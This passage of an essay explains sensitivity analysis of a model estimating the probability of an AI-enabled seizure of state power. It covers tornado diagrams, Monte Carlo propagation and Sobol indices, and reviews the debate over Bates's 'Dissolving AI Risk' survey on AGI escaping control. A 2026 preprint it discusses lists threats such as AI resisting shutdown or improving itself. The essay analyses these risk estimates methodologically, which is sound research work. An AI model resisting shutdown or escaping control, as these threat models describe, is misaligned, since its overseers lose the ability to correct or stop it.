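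The hazard will fall permanently only if something makes seizures harder or less rewarding. Goemans and Marinov describe how seizures can become less rewarding. Suppose a plotter values the status quo at 0.3 and permanent power at 1, has a 50% chance of taking power, and could then keep it with a probability of 80%. The attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than the status quo, so the plotter goes ahead. Now suppose foreign donors insist on elections, and the chance of staying in power without them drops to 40%. After taking power, the plotter would do better to call elections, which are worth 0.5. The coup is still as likely to succeed, but the attempt is now worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the status quo. Goemans and Marinov find that dependence on Western aid made post-coup elections more likely after the Cold War but not before it. A regime that lived on taxes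 from AI companies might have little need of that aid.

This safeguard has also proved impermanent. Chin and Kirkpatrick describe how the African Union, sanctions and the refusal to recognise new juntas were credited with the decline in African coups, before coups began to increase in 2020. After Mali's coup in August 2020, the West African bloc ECOWAS imposed sanctions. It lifted them in October once a nominally civilian government was in place, although the junta still held real power. The junta's leader overthrew that government the following May.

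Individual democracies offer a more hopeful precedent. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) treats a democracy's consolidation as a change point, a definite time in its life when its risk of breakdown drops substantially and stays low. Laws that stop any one person from commanding military AI might produce a similar drop in the risk of AI-enabled power seizure, provided that later governments cannot quietly repeal them.

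The historical record gives little support for a quick return to the old hazard level. Djuve and colleagues date a wave of coups from about 1960 to 1981, and their two periods of frequent breakdowns each lasted more than 80 years. A slow decline, like the one that gives 26%, therefore seems more plausible than an immediate return, unless a specific safeguard brings the hazard down.

Political upheavals can also prolong themselves. Buchheim and Ulbricht argue that outsiders regard a new regime as relatively vulnerable, so one transition makes another more likely, and turbulent periods alternate with stable ones. In Niger, for example, the junta that took power in 2023 faced its most serious challenge on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to it across the capital (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). Repeated seizures in one country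 do not change P, but they would matter if coups spread to other countries. Researchers disagree about whether coups spread. Chin and Kirkpatrick found relatively little evidence of direct spread in Africa. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* argues that plotters do watch successful coups abroad, and that other influences can hide the effect in statistics.

AI might instead break this pattern by making whoever holds power impossible to remove. If a lawful government holds power, an AI-run army that no outside plotter could defeat would bring the hazard of an ordinary coup close to zero, though not the hazard of a self-coup. If the regime seized power, making it impossible to remove doesn't change the chance that the seizure happened, but it greatly increases how long the consequences last. With a removal hazard of 10% a year, a regime in place at the end of the window has a 22% chance of surviving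 another 15 years. In the base case, the probability that a seizure happens during the window and still holds in year 20 is then about 1.8%, compared with 7.9% if nobody can remove the regime.

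## Changing one input at a time: the tornado diagram

The baseline hazard, the window, the multiplier and the break can each change the base-case probability several-fold. A tornado diagram compares these changes on one chart. Each input's bar runs from the result at the input's low value to the result at its high value, with the other inputs held at their base-case values.

### The procedure

*Tornado charts*, part of the manual for the modelling program Analytica, describes how to make the diagram. The analyst chooses an output, here the probability P, and a base case, then gives each input a low and a high value. They calculate the output with one input at its low value and again at its high value, then return that input to its base-case value before changing the next. The difference between the two results is the input's swing. The analyst draws the swings as horizontal bars, with the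 longest on top and a vertical line at the base-case result. The bars get shorter towards the bottom, so the diagram looks like a tornado.

Choosing the ranges takes the most thought. They should be comparable, so that the high value of one input is about as surprising as the high value of another. One way is to use each input's 5th and 95th percentiles, so that there is a 5% chance the true value falls below the range and a 5% chance it falls above. The ranges below reflect the disagreements about historical rates, the length of the transition, and the size and timing of AI's effect. They are round numbers, and only the range for m matches the 5th and 95th percentiles of an explicit distribution.

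| Input | Low and high values | P at low value | P at high value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.03% and 3% a year | 0.8% | 56% | 55 points |
| m | 2 and 50 | 2.2% | 32% | 30 points |
| W | 2 and 15 years | 3.2% | 22% | 19 points |
| f | 0.1 and 1 | 2.8% | 14% | 11 points |

Like the base case, these results are illustrations, not forecasts. The chart's vertical line is at 7.9%. The bar for λ runs from close to zero to past the middle of the scale. The bar for m is about half as long as λ's, the bar for W about a third and the bar for f about a fifth.

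All four bars extend further to the right of the line than to the left. P cannot fall below zero, so no input can lower it by more than 7.9 points from the base case, but an input could raise it by up to 92. The input ranges add to the asymmetry. The high value of λ is ten times its base value and the low value is a tenth of it, so λ rises by 2.7 percentage points a year in one direction and falls by only 0.27 in the other. Saturation reduces the asymmetry, because without it a tenfold λ would give a P of about 79% instead of 56%. The bar for f is nearly even, with 5 points on the left and 6 on the right, because its base value of 0.5 is close to the middle of its range.

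### How the ranges decide the ranking

The top bar is so long because λ varies by a factor of a hundred. An analyst who has already chosen a country might restrict λ to between 0.1% and 0.9% a year. Its bar would then run only from 2.7% to 22%, a swing of 19 points, and m would have the longest bar, with its swing still at 30 points. To match m, λ would have to range from about the base value divided by 4.5 to the base value multiplied by 4.5.

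Another option in Analytica's manual is to vary every input by 10% either way. The swings are then 1.5 points for λ, 1.5 for W, 1.4 for m and 1.2 for f, so near the base case the result is almost equally sensitive to all four inputs. The large differences in the table therefore come mostly from how uncertain the analyst considers each input, and the ranges are the first thing to question if the ranking seems wrong.

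A spider diagram, or spiderplot, plots P against the percentage change in each input, with one curve per input and the same range of changes for all. Here the curves for λ and W would coincide, because P depends only on their product when m and f are fixed. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, object that changing all inputs by the same percentage is rarely realistic. Here f cannot rise by more than 100%, while the high value of λ is 900% above its base. But they also point out that a tornado diagram cannot show a curved relationship, because it uses only two values of each input. Raising λ to 1.5%, half its high value, gives a P of 34%, well over half of the 56% at the end of the bar.

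*Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both charts. It says one advantage of the spiderplot is that it shows how much an input must change to reach a break-even point. For the probability of a seizure to reach 50%, λ would have to be 2.5% a year, W 42 years or m about 91. No value of f would be enough. Only λ can bring the probability to 50% while staying within its range.

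### Probability, log-probability or odds

The chart's scale also affects how large each change looks. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a move from 1% to 2% looks as large as a move from 20% to 40%. The odds of an event with probability P are P/(1 − P), so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and a probability of 90% gives odds of 9.

| Input | Swing in probability | Highest P divided by lowest P | Swing in odds |
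|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 55 points | 68 | 1.27 |
| m | 30 points | 14 | 0.44 |
| W | 19 points | 6.8 | 0.25 |
| f | 11 points | 5.0 | 0.13 |

On the log-probability scale, the bar for λ extends slightly further to the left than to the right, because P falls by a factor of 9.6 at the low value and rises by a factor of 7.1 at the high one. The odds scale stretches the right-hand end, where probabilities are high, so λ's swing grows from less than double m's to almost triple.

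The bars rank in the same order on all three scales. With these ranges, λ and m would rank first and second on any scale that rises with P, because the bar for λ contains the bar for m, which contains the other two. With other ranges, the order can depend on the scale. For example, the Jeffreys prior for an American record with no event gives λ a thousandfold range, which puts P between 0.02% and 20%. In percentage points, λ then has a swing of 20 and ranks second to m. On the log scale, λ is far ahead, because P varies roughly 900-fold across λ's range and 14-fold across m's.

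Percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to P. Lowering P from 0.2% to 0.02% hardly matters if it might also be 20%. The log scale is better for understanding why two forecasters differ by a factor of a hundred.

### The combinations a tornado leaves out

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes the best-known criticism of the method, with a geometric proof that changing one input at a time explores the possibilities inefficiently. If each input is a dimension, with its range rescaled to a length of 1 and the base case in the middle, then three inputs form a cube, and every point inside it is a combination of values. An analyst who moves one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. All the points the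 analyst visits therefore lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube.

That sphere fills about 52% (π/6) of the cube. The equivalent share is 31% for four inputs and 0.25% for ten. Saltelli and colleagues note in their later review that even these figures overstate how much of the space the analyst explores, because the analyst moves only along the lines of a cross inside the sphere. The tornado covers nine of the 81 combinations of low, central and high values in the working formula.

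The geometry shows how much the analyst has left unexamined, but not how wrong the conclusions will be. If the effects of the inputs added up, those nine results would be enough to calculate the other 72. That calculation fails when there are interactions, which Saltelli and colleagues define as cases where the effect of changing two inputs together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

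The working formula has strong interactions. Raising λ to 3% adds 48 points to the base case, and raising m to 50 adds 24. If the two effects were additive, raising both would give 80%. The actual result is 98%:

H = 0.03 × 5 × [1 + 49 × 0.5] = 3.825, so P = 1 − exp(−3.825) = 97.8%

*Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020), a paper on climate-economy models, splits a change like this into the effect of each input alone and the effect of their interaction. Of the 90-point rise, λ alone accounts for 48 points, m alone for 24 and the interaction for the remaining 18. The interaction arises because m multiplies λ, and it would be much larger without saturation.

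A two-way table, which changes two inputs together, makes this visible:

| | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| λ = 0.3% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 32% |
| λ = 3% | 20% | 56% | 98% |

The tornado diagram shows only the table's middle row and middle column. In the diagram, P ranges from 2.2% to 32% as m changes, but the same change in m moves P by less than four points for the stable democracy in the top row and by 78 points for the coup-prone country in the bottom row. Even two-way tables for all six pairs of the four inputs would leave out cases where three or four inputs change together.

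Interactions can also reduce the joint effect. In the coup-prone country, where P is 56%, raising m to 50 alone adds 42 points and raising W to 15 years alone adds 35. Raising both gives a P of just under 100%, less than the 133% obtained by adding the separate increases to 56%, so this interaction is negative.

An input at the bottom of the tornado can still be important. The exposure fraction, f, has a swing of 11 points in the base case, but in the coup-prone country the same change in f moves P from 25% to 78%, a bar almost as long as the one for λ at the top of the original chart. If m is only 2, the swing of f shrinks to 1.3 points, because the timing of AI's effect hardly matters when the effect is small.

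The longest bar understates the uncertainty of the estimate. It runs from 0.8% to 56%, whereas the 81 combinations range from 0.07% to practically 100%. The diagram also relies on the assumption that one input can change while the others stay fixed. If the added yearly risk rises in proportion as the transition shortens, the bar for W shrinks to 3.5 percentage points and becomes the shortest, just below f.

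### How common the problem is

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers that dealt with sensitivity or uncertainty in models, published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 fields. They report that 42% failed the elementary requirement to explore the space of the inputs properly. This figure matches their field-by-field counts, where 215 of 512 classified sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time, but those counts include papers that belong to several fields more than once. When each paper is counted once, 34% used one-at-a-time methods, 41% used global methods (which change all the inputs together), and 25% had no clear method or no sensitivity analysis.

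One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, but Saltelli and colleagues found 57 papers, or 20%, that clearly applied it to a nonlinear one. Including the 125 papers where either the method or the model's linearity was unclear raises their estimate to 65%. Saltelli's earlier article, *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), gave a much higher figure of 96%. That figure is probably too high because it came from searching papers for the names of global techniques. Saltelli and colleagues later acknowledged that such a search misses simpler global methods, such as plotting random results against each input.

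Practice still varies by field. Kozlova and Yeomans examined 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing investments that managers can postpone or change. Of these, 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two, and only four papers used global methods.

### When a tornado is enough

The diagram is easy to produce and check. For the working formula, it takes only nine calculations, which anyone can repeat by hand. Because only one input moves at a time, any change in the result must come from that input. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to interpret, but they also suggest a less creditable reason for its popularity, which is that a global analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) mentions tornado charts that went to the top management of multinational companies to show which inputs needed attention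 and which they could ignore.

The diagram can also help experts settle disagreements about an input's range. According to *Implications for the Manager*, from a textbook on decision analysis, they can agree more quickly on how to treat the input if its bar stays short even with the widest range any of them proposes. This is sensible when the experts agree on the base case. With the working formula, they would first have to agree on λ and m. Otherwise, they might dismiss f using values for a stable democracy and then apply the result to a coup-prone one.

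Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper by specialists in the subject, call analysis around a single base case simple and intuitive, but appropriate only in very specific circumstances. A linear model is the clearest example, and the working formula comes close to being one after a change of scale. Taking logarithms of the cumulative hazard gives

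ln H = ln λ + ln W + ln[1 + (m − 1)f]

On this scale, the effects of λ, W and the combination of m and f add up exactly, so an analyst can find most of the missing combinations by multiplying. The high λ multiplies H by 10 and the high m multiplies it by 4.64, so together they raise it from 0.0825 to 3.83, which converts to the same 98% as before. A tornado of H on a log scale thus avoids most of the criticism, but its axis shows a less familiar quantity.

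The exception is the pair m and f, which still interact inside the bracket. With both at their low values, multiplying their separate effects gives an H of 0.008, about half the correct 0.0165. A second set of one-at-a-time changes, starting from the case where all the inputs have changed, can detect such interactions. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, show that moving one input back from that case gives its total effect, including its interactions. Returning λ to 0.3% from the 98% case lowers P by 66 points. Raising λ from the base case added 48 points, so the interaction accounts for the other 18.

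The shortcut through logarithms fails if AI also opens a new route to power, because this adds a hazard to λ, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into a separate term for each input. An analyst can draw a separate bar for the choice between multiplying λ and adding to it, but the bar's length again depends on the base case. Replacing the multiplier with an added hazard of 2% a year moves P by 3 points when λ is 0.3%, which would be the shortest bar on the chart, and by about 9 points when λ is 0.03%, which would be the longest.

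## Changing all inputs together: Monte Carlo propagation

The tornado diagram covers only nine combinations of input values and does not show how likely each one is. Monte Carlo propagation removes both limits. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value for every input at random, calculates the probability of a seizure, and repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times. With the ranges from the tornado diagram, the calculated probabilities have a median of about 8% and a mean of about 19%, and 90% of them lie between 0.4% and 81%. Like the base case, these figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

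An analyst who wants a single number therefore has to choose between two, one more than twice as large as the other. The same choice caused a long argument over a 2022 estimate of AI risk, where the two numbers were 1.6% and 9.65%.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a probability distribution for each of λ, m, W and f, and decide which of them tend to move together.
2. Draw one value of each input at random from these distributions.
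3. Calculate H = λW[1 + (m − 1)f] and convert it to a probability, P = 1 − exp(−H).
4. Store P and go back to step 2, until there are, say, 10,000 values.
5. Summarise the values by their median, their mean, and their 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90% of them.

One draw might have λ = 0.1% a year, m = 20, W = 3 years and f = 0.4, which gives P = 2.5%. The next might have λ = 1% a year, m = 6, W = 9 years and f = 0.7, which gives P = 33%.

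Because the draws are random, two runs give slightly different estimates. In the base case, individual results have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the mean of 10,000 draws is usually within half a point of the exact value. Halving that error takes four times as many draws. Ten thousand draws are enough, because the remaining error is negligible compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

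### Choosing the distributions

The lognormal distribution used earlier for m also suits λ and W, because people's estimates of them differ by multiplicative factors. An estimate of λ is about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

The exposure fraction, f, must lie between 0 and 1, so a lognormal distribution would sometimes produce impossible values. A uniform distribution, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, has the right mean, 0.5, and 90% of its values lie between 0.05 and 0.95. An analyst with a firmer view about timing could use a Beta distribution, which is also limited to values between 0 and 1 but can be concentrated around any of them.

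Other distributions suit some kinds of evidence. An analyst who relies on one country's record for λ can draw from the Gamma distribution derived from that record. For W, they can draw from a short list of weighted scenarios.

Risk analysts often use a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from a low value to a most likely one and falls in a straight line to a high one. It is easy to explain but works badly for ranges this wide. If an analyst enters 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% for λ, most of the triangle's area lies to the right of the peak, because the distance from 0.3% to 3% is ten times the distance from 0.03% to 0.3%. The median is then 1.0%, more than three times the intended central value, which raises the base-case probability from 7.9% to 24%.

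### The base case

The base case can be approximated well by hand, without random draws. On the log scale used in the tornado analysis, the effects of λ, W and the combination of m and f add up to ln H. If the inputs are independent and each one's effect on ln H is roughly normal, then ln H is also roughly normal, and the variances add. The central 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If each range in the tornado diagram is read as a 90% interval, dividing its width in ln H by 3.29 gives the standard deviation of that input's effect. For λ, H changes by a factor of 100 across the range, so the standard deviation is ln(100)/3.29 = 1.400.

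| Input | Range | Factor by which H changes | Standard deviation of the effect on ln H |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.03% to 3% a year | 100 | 1.400 |
| m | 2 to 50 | 17 | 0.861 |
| W | 2 to 15 years | 7.5 | 0.612 |
| f | 0.1 to 1 | 5.3 | 0.505 |

ln H is approximately normal. Its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares, 1.83, and the median H is 0.0825. Moving 1.645 standard deviations below or above the median divides or multiplies H by about 20, giving 0.0041 and 1.67, which correspond to probabilities of 0.4% and 81%. The mean probability has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives 18.9%.

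This calculation is approximate in three ways. The base values of W, m and f are not exactly in the middle of their ranges on a log scale. The effects of m and f on ln H are not independent, because the formula for H multiplies them together. A normal distribution for f's effect also allows some values that correspond to an f above 1. Drawing the four inputs separately would give somewhat different figures, but the differences hardly matter with ranges this wide.

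The distribution also puts odds on the extremes. About one result in eight falls below 1%, and about one in eight exceeds 50%.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

P always rises with H, so the median H gives the median P, 7.9%. The mean is higher because high draws of H raise P much more than low draws reduce it. Dividing the median H by five lowers P by about 6 points, to 1.6%, while multiplying it by five, which is equally likely under the lognormal, raises P by 26 points, to 34%. The one-eighth of results above 50% account for about half of the mean.

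Anyone who wants a single probability that a seizure will happen should use the mean. Suppose each run calculates P and then flips a coin that lands on "seizure" with probability P. Over many runs, the share with a seizure would be the mean P, or 19%. An analyst who accepts the input distributions should therefore use 19% for betting and for calculating the expected benefit of prevention.

The median, by contrast, is the value that P, calculated from the true inputs, is equally likely to fall above or below. An analyst can believe without contradiction that P is probably below 10% and that the chance of a seizure is 19%.

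### Whether more uncertainty means more risk

Uncertainty alone can raise the estimate from 7.9% to 19%, but it can also lower it, depending on what stays fixed as the distribution widens. The table shows two ways of widening the lognormal distribution, starting from an H of 0.0825.

| Standard deviation of ln H | Mean P, with the median H fixed at 0.0825 | Mean P, with the mean H fixed at 0.0825 |
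|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 1.83 | 18.9% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 2.6% |

The right-hand column falls because 1 − exp(−H) is concave, meaning that each extra unit of hazard adds less to the probability than the one before. Suppose H is either 0 or 0.165, with equal chances, so its mean is 0.0825. The probability is then either 0 or 15.2%, with a mean of 7.6%, which is lower than the 7.9% for a certain H of 0.0825. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, the rule that the average of a concave function's results is never higher than its result at the average input.

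Concavity also lowers the estimate in the middle column, but widening the distribution raises it by more, because a lognormal with a fixed median has a higher mean when it is wider. With a standard deviation of 1.83, the mean H is 0.44, more than five times the median. Putting that mean into the formula would give 36%. Concavity reduces this to 19%, still well above 7.9%.

For the United States, with no events in 236 years, the Jeffreys estimate gives a distribution over λ. The average probability over that distribution is 5.4%, which is slightly below the 5.7% calculated from the mean λ but about twice the 2.6% calculated from the median λ.

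Whether allowing for uncertainty raises or lowers an estimate therefore depends on where the central value came from. A historical count gives a mean rate, and allowing for uncertainty around that mean lowers the probability slightly. A guess with a multiplicative range, such as an m of "10, give or take a factor of five", gives a median, and allowing for uncertainty around that median raises the probability.

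The rise also depends on the risk being fairly low to begin with. If the median H is above 1 (a P of 63%), widening the distribution with the median fixed lowers the mean, because P has little room to rise. For a coup-prone country with a median H of 0.825, a standard deviation of 1.83 leaves the mean at 56%, almost the same as the median P.

### Drawing inputs that move together

So far the draws have been independent, but several of the inputs are probably related. To draw two related inputs, start with two independent values, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Then combine them:

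z₃ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·z₂

The new value, z₃, is also standard normal, and its correlation with z₁ is ρ. The analyst sets λ to 0.3% × exp(1.40z₁) and m to 10 × exp(0.98z₃). For inputs that aren't lognormal, the analyst can find z₃'s percentile in the standard normal distribution and take the value at the same percentile of the input's own distribution. Statisticians call this method a Gaussian copula.

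Even the sign of the correlation between λ and m is debatable. Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps rulers most in countries that are still becoming autocratic. Those countries already have a higher λ, which suggests a positive correlation. If AI instead makes it possible to seize power without loyal soldiers, the proportional increase is largest where λ is lowest, and the correlation is negative. In the approximation above, a correlation of 0.5 raises the mean to 21% and widens the 90% interval to 0.2%–94%. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the mean to 16% and narrows the interval to 0.7%–60%. The median stays at 7.9% in both cases.

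Analysts often find it easier to model the cause of a relationship than to guess a correlation. Someone who thinks a shorter transition brings a higher yearly risk can draw W first and calculate m from it, with random variation added. The AI Futures Project's simulation links early automation to a fast transition in this way, through parameters that affect both.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The best-known dispute about means and medians in this field concerns a different outcome, a catastrophe in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) starts from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, which divides the path to such a catastrophe into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. Bates adapted the steps and asked readers of three online forums how likely each one was, assuming that somebody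 invents AGI and that the earlier steps have happened. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
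| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. Bates objected that this treats each average as certain, and borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to study why humans have found no alien civilisations. Bates made 5,000 synthetic estimates, each by picking one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplying the six answers.

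Just over half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. Most estimates are low because a single low answer makes the product of the whole chain low. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Bates gave a single figure of 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it involves converting each probability to odds, multiplying all n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. For 10% and 50%, the odds are 1/9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1/3, which converts to 25%. The ordinary mean is 30%. For the 5,000 synthetic estimates, the ordinary mean was about 9.65%, six times the 1.6% figure. In the base case for power seizure, the choice between the two means is a choice between about 10% and 19%.

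In a comment on the essay, Rheingans-Yoo argued that a geometric mean is the wrong way to average over different worlds we might live in. Suppose you flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, you flip a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time, and if it lands tails, you flip one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, the ordinary mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and, by symmetry, 9.9% for tails, so the two probabilities don't add up to 100%.

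Bates replied that the calculation had used odds, which the essay's wording had left unclear. With odds of 99 and 1/99, the geometric mean is 1 and the probability is 50%, so the objection fails for that example. Rheingans-Yoo accepted that this was better and offered a harder case, in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The ordinary mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, so anyone using it would turn down a profitable bet.

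Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but considered the choice secondary, since any average hides the distribution. On this view, policy should depend on how high the risk is. If it is high, it may be worth giving up much of AGI's economic benefit to prevent a catastrophe, and if it is low, governments could treat it more as they treat natural pandemics. A strategy designed for the average might suit neither case. That is a good reason to publish the whole distribution and to look for evidence of how high the risk is, but it doesn't make 1.6% a fair probability for someone who has to bet before finding out.

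The debate resumed when the essay won a third prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the comments on Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, saying it has given the most accurate results when combining forecasts of complex events.

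Both can be right, because they average different things. When several people forecast the same event, each has some information and makes some errors, and past accuracy can help show which way of pooling their answers works best. The draws in a Monte Carlo simulation are mutually exclusive possibilities, each with an assigned chance of being true, so the laws of probability require the ordinary mean. This makes 19% the right single figure for the power-seizure simulation. Bates's synthetic estimates are harder to classify, because each combines answers from up to six people and may match nobody's opinion.

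Sevilla considered this mixing the essay's more serious fault, because it assumes that a person's answers to the six questions are unrelated. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% for every step and another gives 95%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. Drawing each answer at random from either forecaster gives a mean of only 3.6%, because most of the synthetic chains contain several low answers. The essay itself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When Bates later multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from about 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%.

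The ordinary mean can be calculated without simulation. When factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Multiplying the six mean answers gives 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 draws. More uncertainty about the steps lowers the median of such a chain but doesn't change its mean. Whether the median risk falls or rises depends on how the analyst frames the problem. If safety requires six things to go right, extra uncertainty lowers the median chance of safety and so raises the median risk.

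### Simulations from 2026

Independent draws cause a different problem in a June 2026 preprint that estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The preprint lists six threats, such as AI that improves itself or resists being shut down. Each threat has a starting probability of 10% to 20% and two or three barriers that might stop it, each with a probability of failing. The model multiplies the probabilities for each threat and adds the six results. With triangular distributions for all the inputs and 1,000 draws, the median is 12.8% and the 90% interval runs from 11.3% to 14.4%.

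That interval is narrow for a question on which experts differ so widely. This is largely because the model draws every input independently, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving the six starting probabilities together to their low or high values changes the estimate to 8.2% or 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the interval. Moving every input together would give about 4% or 30%.

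The inputs are probably correlated, because the same alignment techniques appear as a barrier against three of the threats. If they are weaker than expected against one threat, they will probably be weaker against the others. The narrow interval is better read as describing the uncertainty about the total only if the errors in more than twenty separate judgements are unrelated. The preprint presents it as a sign of robustness, though it acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk.

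### Assumed uncertainty is not evidence

A simulation carries the analyst's uncertainty through the formula, but it adds no evidence about the inputs. If the analyst narrows the range for λ from 0.03%–3% to 0.1%–0.9%, the mean in the base case falls from 19% to about 15%, and the top of the 90% interval falls from 81% to 53%. The output is the same whether the analyst narrowed the range after studying a particular country or out of overconfidence. Running more draws only gives a more precise calculation of what the analyst's assumptions imply.

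*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more basic objection to numbers of this kind. Forecasters have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. The essay argues that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For estimates of power seizure, this objection is weaker for λ, because people have often seized states, and much stronger for m and f. A lognormal distribution for m, for example, represents someone's beliefs about a multiplier that nobody has observed.

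An analyst can include uncertainty about the formula in the random draws. For example, each run could first draw whether a break happens. If there is a 50% chance that AI never raises the hazard, half the runs use H = λW, and the mean falls from 19% to 11.5%. The same method works for the choice between multiplying the old risk and adding a new one. The analyst then has to justify the weights on the alternatives, which are also judgements, and any structure that nobody thought to include still has a weight of zero. Bates's simulation used only one structure for the path to catastrophe, which is among the limitations listed in the essay.

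## Which inputs dominate the result

The variance in the probability of a seizure across a Monte Carlo simulation can be divided among the inputs. With the illustrative ranges and a logarithmic scale, the baseline hazard λ accounts for about 59% of the variance, the multiplier m for 22%, the window W for 11% and the exposure fraction f for 8%. This ranking depends on how uncertain the analyst is about λ. If the analyst has chosen a country and can place its λ between 0.1% and 0.9% a year, m ranks first with 41%.

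### First-order and total shares

The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after Ilya Sobol', who worked out the full method in 1993. Write Y for the result and X_i for one of the inputs. The first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index for λ, the analyst fixes λ at one value and averages the result over all the other inputs, then repeats this for every value of λ. The index is the variance of those averages, weighted by how likely each value of λ is, divided by the total variance. When the inputs are independent, Saltelli and colleagues interpret the index as the expected fraction by which the variance would fall if the analyst could fix that input.

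The total index approaches the question from the other side:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X_i)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X_i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except X_i. It includes every interaction that involves X_i. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) shows that, with three inputs, the total index of the first is S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃, where S₁₂ is the share due to the interaction of inputs 1 and 2. For independent inputs, the first-order indices add up to at most 100% and the total indices to at least 100%.

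If an input has a high first-order index, learning its true value would remove much of the spread in the result. The analyst can fix an input at any reasonable value if its total index is low. A low first-order index is not enough, because the input could still matter a good deal in combination with others.

### Shares on a log scale

The two indices are equal only when the input enters the result as a separate term in a sum, according to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024). The logarithm of the cumulative hazard, ln H, is close to such a sum because only m and f interact. The variances of independent terms add, so each input's share is the variance of its logarithm divided by the total. These variances are the squares of the standard deviations used for the Monte Carlo approximation.

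| Input | Log-variance | Share | Share if λ is between 0.1% and 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.96 | 59% | 25% |
| m | 0.74 | 22% | 41% |
| W | 0.38 | 11% | 21% |
| f | 0.25 | 8% | 14% |
| Total | 3.33 | 100% | 100% |

Narrowing λ reduces its log-variance from 1.96 to 0.45, which lowers the total to 1.82. The other three log-variances stay the same, so each makes up a larger share of the total.

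The input known least precisely in ratio terms generally dominates, whatever its size. A λ of 0.3% that could be ten times too high or too low contributes the same share of the uncertainty as a λ of 3% with the same tenfold doubt. Each share is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input's range. The logarithm of λ's hundredfold range is 2.3 times that of W's 7.5-fold range, so λ's share is more than five times as large. For m and f, the relevant ratio is the change they cause in H. The range of m covers a factor of 25 but changes H only 17-fold, because m does not multiply the historical part of the hazard.

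So λ and m tie when λ's range also covers a factor of 17, for example from 0.07% to 1.2%. The defensible range for the United States, 0.03% to 0.64%, covers a factor of about 20. That puts λ at 38% and m at 34%, which is too close to rank them when both ranges are matters of judgement. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) describes one precaution, calculating the indices for several input distributions to check whether the conclusions hold, and the ranking of λ and m fails that check.

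### Where the rule breaks down

Readers care about the probability P, and the shares differ on that scale. The figures below use the full range for λ and the same lognormal approximation as before.

| Input | Share for ln H | First-order share for P | Total share for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 59% | 51% | 66% |
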